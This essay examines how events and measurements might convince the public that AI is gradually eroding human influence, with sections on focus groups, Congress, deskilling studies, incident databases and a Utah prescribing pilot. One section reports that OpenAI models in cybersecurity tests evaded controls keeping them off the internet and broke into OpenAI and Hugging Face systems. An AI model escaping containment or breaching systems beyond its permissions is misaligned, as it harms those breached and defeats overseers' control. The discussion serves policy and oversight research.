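Whether events can persuade people who do not already connect them to climate change may depend on the type of event. Exposure to droughts, floods and wildfires was more strongly related to policy support among people who made little connection between such weather and climate change, while exposure to heatwaves and tropical cyclones was more strongly related to support among those who did make the connection. Political loyalties can also limit an event's effect. Cologna and colleagues cite an American study in which exposure to wildfires increased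 pro-environment voting in Democratic areas but not in Republican ones.

Any effect seems to fade quickly. *Extreme weather events and climate change concern* (Konisky, Hughes and Kaylor, 2016) found that Americans who had recently experienced extreme weather were modestly more concerned about climate change, but weather further in the past made no difference. Researchers have no single figure for how long attention lasts. DeLeo and colleagues describe the typical focusing event as lasting from a few weeks to a couple of months. They say the opportunity to change policy closes once the public and the media move on from the disaster and the recovery. Campaigners who wait for a disaster before drafting their proposals may therefore be too late.

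### What an AI incident did in focus groups

In July 2026, people who warn about AI got a real event to point to. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that OpenAI models undergoing internal cybersecurity tests got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot".

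The research firm Engagious happened to be testing messages about AI risk at the time, to find a convincing case for regulating AI. It held focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women on 28 and 29 July, and again on 13 and 20 August. These were dial tests, in which people turn a dial while listening to show how they feel about each part of a message.

The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, to make catastrophe believable. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For August, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of the Hugging Face incident. Most participants had never heard of it, and many were horrified. According to Engagious, future dangers that had sounded like speculation in July now seemed plausible, and the new script worked with both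 liberals and conservatives.

This is a striking change from the previous October, when existential risk was the least compelling theme in a survey by Trippenbach and colleagues. People may have lacked an example of the danger at that point, rather than rejected it.

Another change to the script matters more for gradual disempowerment. In July, the claim that "AI is making people dumber" did poorly because people who used AI didn't think it had made *them* dumber, though they did worry about children. In August, "AI is dehumanizing" did much better, especially with liberals. A claim that people are losing influence could fail for the same reason as the July claim. Ruth, the imaginary housing officer, might resent being told that she has become a rubber stamp. She might more readily agree that families now have to plead with a machine, because that describes how the office treats people without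 accusing her.

The focus groups are weak evidence that the incident caused the change. Engagious does not say how many people took part, and focus groups are usually small. It did not randomly assign people to one script or the other. It also made several changes at once in the August script, which dropped the executives, replaced "dumber" with "dehumanizing" and admitted that AI risk can sound like science fiction. That admission alone may have made sceptics more receptive. Participants responded by mentioning *The Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and particular episodes of *Star Trek*.

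A better test would randomly vary only whether the script included the incident. It would also have separate questions about AI systems escaping control and about people gradually losing influence to systems that work as intended.

Engagious' July results also suggest that people may not need to believe in a catastrophe to support policies. Whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks, participants supported all six policies it tested, such as requiring companies to report incidents. Conservatives were wary of "more regulation" in general but more open to specific measures, while some liberals doubted that the government would enforce them.

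### Attention in Washington

OpenAI disclosed its role in the incident on 21 July. Within two days, members of the House of Representatives had unveiled a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky AI models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing models to another bill, the FRONTIER Act (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

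Laws did not follow as quickly. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. On 29 September, ten weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, AI executives signed a voluntary safety accord with President Donald Trump, who had called warnings about AI safety a "hoax" earlier that month. Ten weeks is a short time for Congress, which took well over a year to pass a law after the *Exxon Valdez* spill. But if attention fades within a couple of months, the bills' supporters may need another incident to get them passed.

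Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% of Americans were concerned about a potential threat from AI to human survival, and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. The poll cannot show that the incident was responsible for these views. In the same month, an Anthropic researcher's resignation over existential risk also went viral, and Amodei, the company's chief executive, called on the industry to slow down.

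Not everyone accepted what had happened. Platformer's *a big week for ai denialism* quotes a social media user who called the attack "a marketing pitch" for OpenAI's models. Platformer calls this ridiculous, noting that law enforcement became involved. Still, an event that a company reports about its own product is easier to doubt than a flood on a nearby street.

### Which danger does an event make believable?

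An event mainly supports belief in the kind of danger it resembles. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that AI systems escaping human control is a serious danger, and also a 20% chance that gradual disempowerment is. She then learns that a model has broken out of a test. If she thinks this was three times as likely to happen if escape is a serious danger as if it is not, her odds rise from 1:4 to 3:4, or from 20% to about 43%. But the breakout is little evidence about whether obedient systems will replace people in offices and ministries. If she thinks it was equally likely whether or not gradual disempowerment is a serious danger, her estimate for gradual disempowerment should stay at 20%.

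Real people don't reason this neatly, and the incident could make them warier of AI in general. A council that had read about it might hesitate to hand its housing decisions to an AI. Human oversight also failed in the incident, as Platformer notes that OpenAI took several days to notice what its models had done. A campaigner could use that delay to show how hard it is for people to supervise systems that act faster than they do.

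But the remedies proposed in Congress were for models that escape. A kill switch would not help the families in Ruth's office, because the system there does what the council bought it to do. If the experienced officers had already left, switching it off could leave nobody able to allocate the flats. The incident could make gradual disempowerment harder to explain by leading people to think AI is dangerous only when it disobeys. Nixon made a similar complaint about the attacks of 11 September 2001.

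### What event would show people losing influence?

The most likely event is a scandal over wrong decisions. Ruth's system might turn away hundreds of families by mistake, just as the Horizon software made honest branch managers look like thieves. This would be harmful and easy to report, but the obvious lesson would be that the council needs more accurate software. Kulveit and colleagues worry about people losing influence even when the software is accurate.

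A breakdown would come closer. If the system failed for a fortnight and the council could not let any flats, residents would immediately see how much the council depended on it. The breakdown would also fit Birkland's definition well, since it would be sudden and local, and officials and the public would learn of it at the same time. But the council would probably explain it as a technical fault and buy a backup system, which would leave its officers with no more influence than before.

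A failed strike would show the loss of leverage more directly. Suppose every housing officer walked out and the council went on letting flats as usual. The strike would have a date, a picket line and people to interview, so journalists could cover it. But the evidence of lost leverage would be that lettings continued without disruption, which the council could present as a success. The strike would also come too late for the officers, who would learn from its failure that they had already lost their leverage.

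The event can, however, be a resignation rather than a disaster. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* cites a report that senators from both parties were negotiating a safety bill prompted largely by the Anthropic researcher's resignation. A judge or a senior civil servant could likewise resign, saying that approving the machine's decisions had become a formality. This would give a slow change a date and a witness with some authority, although critics could treat it as one person's grievance.

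A court ruling might be harder to dismiss. DeLeo and colleagues note that some theories of policy change count important rulings as shocks, alongside disasters. If a council refused a family a flat, the family could ask a court to establish who had made the decision. The court might find that no official had considered the case or had the power to change the result, which would matter even if the system had ranked the family correctly. Such a finding would be less dramatic than a model breaking out of a test, but the family could bring the case while the council still employed people who could resume making these decisions.

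## Is there anything to count in AI erosion?

A court ruling or a resignation can draw attention to a loss of influence, but it cannot show whether the loss is part of a trend. To show a trend, campaigners would need a measurement repeated over many years. Climate campaigners have the Keeling Curve, the record of carbon dioxide in the air at the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii.

### Why the carbon dioxide record is convincing

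Charles David Keeling, of the Scripps Institution of Oceanography, took the first reading on 29 March 1958, finding 313 parts per million (ppm) of carbon dioxide. In May 2026 the level averaged 432 ppm, according to UC San Diego's *Annual Carbon Dioxide Peak Reaches 432 Parts per Million* (2026). Carbon dioxide peaks every May and then falls as plants grow, so annual averages give a fairer comparison. *CO2 is piling up faster every decade* (2026) lists averages of 316 ppm for 1959 and 427 ppm for 2025.

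The carbon dioxide record is long, and a second team can check it. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) has run its own measurements alongside those of Scripps since 1974 (NOAA, *Trends in Atmospheric Carbon Dioxide (CO2)*, 2026). For May 2026, the two teams' figures differed by 0.3 ppm. When lava buried the observatory's access road in 2022, both teams measured on a neighbouring volcano until they could return.

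The curve also has a fixed baseline. The 2025 average was 147 ppm, or just over 50%, above the pre-industrial level of about 280 ppm. If each year were instead compared with the level five years earlier, much as people seem to judge the weather, a typical year since 1959 would be only 8 or 9 ppm above normal.

Finally, scientists know why carbon dioxide is rising. Carbon from fossil fuels has a distinctive mix of isotopes, and its traces in the air have grown as people burned more fuel. The curve doesn't measure harm, but physics connects carbon dioxide to warming. An AI measure would need a similar connection between what researchers count and the loss of human influence that worries Kulveit and colleagues.

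### Do doctors lose skill after working with AI?

One promising measurement is the adenoma detection rate, the share of a doctor's colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Adenomas are growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and patients of doctors with higher detection rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

In *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced AI software to spot growths. They counted only the examinations that doctors did without the software, in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that the adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence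 interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the earlier rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 184 of the later patients, but they found them in 145.

Nobody randomly assigned doctors to work with AI, so a change in the patients, the season or some other trend could explain part of the drop. The review found no other study with direct evidence on whether doctors lose skill in this way.

A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, which can be determined without laboratory analysis. Among the six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before AI and 27.2% afterwards.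 Among the seven less experienced ones, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards. Neither group's final rate differed significantly from its first.

Both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may therefore be temporary. Doctors might not regain the skill, however, if hospitals never take the software away.

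The Norwegian trial is also too imprecise to rule out a loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.76 to 1.12. From a starting rate of 28.3%, that is consistent with a final rate anywhere between about 23% and about 31%. Six doctors did worse at the end than at the start, five did better and two stayed about the same.

Other studies are more encouraging but also have weaknesses. Pedersen and colleagues cite a study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' unaided detection held steady over three years, though practice may have improved their skills enough to mask a loss. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that trainees who learned with AI performed better later, but they studied only six endoscopists.

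Researchers have a good baseline for doctors' unaided detection, which is the same doctors' performance before AI. The record is short and the cause of the Polish drop is uncertain, but a national registry such as Norway's could help with both problems.

The measure's main weakness is that it tracks skill rather than influence. *Who's in Charge?*, the study of conversations with AI assistants, points out that someone who navigates by GPS may lose the ability to navigate by the stars without losing any control over where they go. But losing skill affects influence when doctors are supposed to catch the machine's mistakes or might need to work without it.

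### What people hand over in conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?* comes closer to measuring influence. Its authors work at Anthropic, the University of Toronto and the ACS Research Group, and two of them also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. They used AI to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week in December 2025. They call people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not truly their own, or their actions conflict with their values.

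The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what someone values, so they mainly measured disempowerment potential, which is the potential for a conversation to have one of these effects. They graded it as none, mild, moderate or severe. The potential is mild when a user asks whether to send a message now but keeps control of the decision, and severe when a user hands over many decisions in different parts of life. The researchers accept that potential is not harm. Doctors also have it, because patients depend on them for medicines and for an understanding of their own health.

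The most common severe type was the potential to distort a user's beliefs, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. The researchers also found signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief and acted on it. In another 0.018%, they seemed to have acted against their own values, for example by sending a message Claude wrote and then regretting it. The true figures are probably higher, since few people return to a chatbot to complain about advice they took.

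The rates depended heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe disempowerment potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

Classification errors matter a great deal when severe cases are this rare. The AI classifier came within one grade of human raters more than 95% of the time, but there were only four grades, so an error of one grade can turn a moderate case into a severe one. If the classifier wrongly labelled 1 in 2,000 ordinary conversations as severe, those mistakes would account for about two-thirds of the 0.076%.

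Among the study's conversations with user feedback, moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May. The researchers do not know why, and the mix of users who submit feedback may have changed. Users also gave the conversations with this potential a thumbs-up more often than average, so a company that tracked only satisfaction would miss the problem.

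The record covers just one year, and only Anthropic can extend it. There is also no baseline from before AI, because nobody knows how often friends, horoscopes or self-help books had the same effects on people. The researchers suggest that individual effects could become a problem for society if teams of people and AI outcompete people working alone while expressing human values less faithfully, but their data cannot test this.

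### Proposed indices of human influence

Kulveit and colleagues propose separate measures for the economy, culture and politics. For example, they would track the share of popular content created mainly by people, and the role of AI in courts and security forces. They also suggest using the complexity of legislation as a rough guide to whether people can still understand their laws. But legislators can write complex laws without AI, so a rise in complexity would be weak evidence that AI was the cause.

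The share of national income that goes to workers has a much longer record, over a century in the United States. However, trade and union strength can also change it, and like employment, it does not show who makes decisions.

*Memetic Capture* (2026) proposes a more detailed index of human influence over culture, with four parts. One of them, the production score, is 1 minus the sum of AI's shares of output in each field, weighted by the field's importance. Suppose AI makes 40% of news and 20% of music. With equal weights, the score is 1 − (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.70. If news has a weight of 0.8 and music 0.2, the score is 0.64, even though AI's share of each field is the same.

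The selection score is the share of decisions about what audiences see that have meaningful human oversight. The person overseeing a decision must have the authority to override the algorithm and do so more often than a set minimum. The minimum would exclude people who approve everything, but the score would also show a loss of oversight when the software improved and needed fewer corrections. Editors could restore their score by overriding good recommendations.

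A third score compares the social time people spend with one another and with AI. The last score compares the diversity of AI-made culture with a human baseline, using Shannon entropy, a measure of how evenly things are spread across categories. If people write equally in two languages, the entropy is 1 bit. If AI writes 90% of its output in one of them, its entropy is about 0.47 bits, making it less than half as diverse by this measure. But AI output as varied as human culture would get the top score even if people had no influence over it.

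*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) is more theoretical and lists four requirements for an index of lost control. The index should not depend on assumptions about which goals people are likely to have. It should measure people's ability to steer events rather than their luck. Its values of zero and one should each have a clear meaning, and it should be able to represent a loss.

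The requirement about luck rules out many obvious measures. POWER, a well-known measure from AI research, averages how well someone could do across many possible goals. A person who received rewards whatever they did would score highly while controlling nothing. Living standards have the same flaw. Citizens with a generous state income but no say in how the state runs would look empowered, although Kulveit and colleagues would call them relatively disempowered.

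*The Iceberg Index* (2025) already measures how exposed workers' skills are to AI. It found that GDP, income and unemployment each explained less than 5% of the variation in this exposure among US states, which is a good reason not to rely on ordinary economic statistics. But exposure concerns what AI could do, so a worker with highly exposed skills may not have lost any influence.

### Can slow harm enter a record of AI incidents?

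Records of AI incidents are hard to use as a source of numbers because researchers do not agree on what to count. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) notes that there was no consensus definition as of July 2025. Its own working definition covers events that caused harm or nearly did.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has a broader definition. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an "event, circumstance or series of events" in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. Perset and Aranda chose this wording partly because small incidents can add up to a serious one, and they accept that harm can continue for a long time.

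Slow harm can therefore count as an OECD incident, but only if it damages health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. Damage to democratic processes can qualify under some of these headings. Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk fits the definition well because it consists of many smaller harms. Gradual disempowerment fits less easily because each step may be harmless or even welcome, in which case there would be no small incidents to count.

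AI erosion could more easily count as a hazard than as an incident. The OECD defines a hazard as something that could plausibly lead to an incident. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* uses its definitions of both terms.

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, counts a risk as an incident only once it has turned into a harm. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, call this definition "eventy". Reports that don't meet it can enter as "issues". One of the paper's examples is a news story about a Chinese AI "prosecutor" that could press charges. The story describes a state handing an important power to a machine, but it did not count as an incident because no harmful event had happened yet.

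*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets out the current rules, under which "a general risk, trend, or criticism is not enough" to qualify as an incident. An ongoing episode can qualify if editors can trace it, and they date it from the first known harm. Editors class a study as an issue if it reports a pattern without identifying particular cases, as they probably would with the Polish endoscopy study and the Claude study.

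Editors could record an incident if the system in Ruth's imaginary housing office wrongly refused one family a flat. But if it correctly refused a thousand families, and none of them could reach a person with the power to reconsider, editors would probably log it as an issue at most.

A rise in recorded incidents would not prove that AI was doing more harm, either. The database grew from fewer than 100 incidents in November 2020 to just over 400 in December 2022. But unlike the atmospheric measurements taken at Mauna Loa, that total depends on how many people use AI, what journalists report and how much editors can process.

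### Charting a prescribing pilot in Utah

In October 2026, the company Nolla Health announced that Utah had authorised its AI to issue initial prescriptions for acne. *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) reports that the pilot lasts one year and covers only topical treatments. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that doctors become less involved over three stages.

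ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes three stages of physician review. In the first, which covers the first 100 patients, two physicians must independently approve each prescription before the patient receives it. In the second, which covers up to 500 patients, the AI prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. In the third, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case that involves a side effect or that the AI passes to a doctor.

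The table shows what would happen if each patient received one prescription, the second stage ended with the 500th patient, and physicians later reviewed only the 10% sample.

| Patients so far | Did a physician approve the latest prescription first? | Share of all prescriptions approved first | Share of all prescriptions reviewed at any time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| 200 | No | 50% | 100% |
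| 500 | No | 20% | 100% |
| 1,000 | No | 10% | 55% |
| 5,000 | No | 2% | 19% |

A graph of the running share would show a smooth decline after the 100th patient, but the change in Utah is sudden. Two doctors approve the 100th patient's prescription, and no doctor sees the 101st patient's before it goes out. A yes-or-no chart is more accurate here because the rules change in steps, even though that kind of chart made a steady change look sudden in the case of the frozen lake.

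The result still depends on which question is charted. A chart of whether a physician reviews every case would change from yes to no after the 500th patient, while a chart of whether patients can message a physician would stay at yes. A fair graphic would show all three, as with the bodies of water in the frozen-lake example.

These charts show delegation rather than harm, and patients may well benefit from the delegation, since they can get treatment for $4.99 a month without waiting for an appointment. The staging is also a safeguard. Before each new stage, the AI must have agreed with physicians in 95% of cases and caused no serious adverse events, and the state must approve the move in writing. These conditions resemble pre-agreed triggers, except that meeting them loosens oversight.

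The safeguard can miss rare harms with so few patients. If the AI caused a serious adverse event in 1 in every 170 patients, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none among 500.

An earlier Utah pilot, in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions, has already led to disagreement over staging. Stanford's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that the health law scholar Michelle Mello counts staging among the pilot's "meaningful safeguards". The advocacy group Public Citizen cites Mello's article in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), but warns that under such designs human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". Both descriptions are accurate, because a series of checks can protect the first patients and still end with doctors seeing few of the later ones.

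Doctronic's early results also show why the share of approved prescriptions doesn't fully measure human influence. Doctors checked everything in the first stage, but Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* quotes Doctronic's Matt Pavelle as saying that "the AI is still doing all the work". The doctors agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew. The sample was small and the doctors worked for Doctronic, but they disagreed with the other 9%, which suggests that they were not approving everything automatically.

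If the doctors' agreement with the software later rose to 99%, it would be hard to know whether the software had improved or the doctors had stopped paying attention. Reviewers could find out by mixing in a few cases with deliberate errors and counting how many the doctors caught.

### Which measures could support an honest public graph

Doctors' unaided detection rate is the best candidate available now. A registry could publish a graph of it every year, with a fixed line for the rate before AI and a band for the uncertainty. The graph should be titled as a measure of skill without AI, since it doesn't measure influence. The registry would have to publish it even if the rate stayed flat, as the Norwegian results suggest it might.

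A graph of delegation could also avoid misleading readers if it covered one kind of decision and marked each change in the rules. For first prescriptions in Utah, it would show the share that a person approved before the patient received them. According to Nolla, no US state had previously authorised AI to issue these, so the baseline is close to 100%. The graph should count every first prescription for acne in the state, not only those in the pilot. If Utah had 50,000 such prescriptions a year, and 400 of the pilot's first 500 went out without a doctor's prior approval, those 400 would be 80% of the pilot's total but only 0.8% of the state's.

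The planted-error test would come closest to measuring influence, because it would show whether the people in charge can still notice a bad decision and change it. Ruth's council could run the same test on its housing list. If the council caught and changed fewer of the planted errors over time, that would be a warning even if the system itself made few mistakes. The council would need to correct the planted errors before they affected a family.

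The Claude rates are not ready for a public graph. They could become useful if Anthropic took a random sample every year, reclassified the old conversations whenever it changed the classifier, and let outsiders check the results. Neither incident counts nor the cultural index can show the public a reliable trend, because the counts depend too much on press coverage and the index depends too much on how its components are weighted.

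Whichever measure they choose, researchers need to start measuring before the baseline disappears. Scientists can use other methods to trace carbon dioxide levels from long before 1958, but nobody can measure doctors' unaided skill once they have stopped working unaided. Long records also need steady funding. Scientific American (2026) reports that a US budget proposal for 2027 would cut funding for Mauna Loa, which has the most famous of these records.
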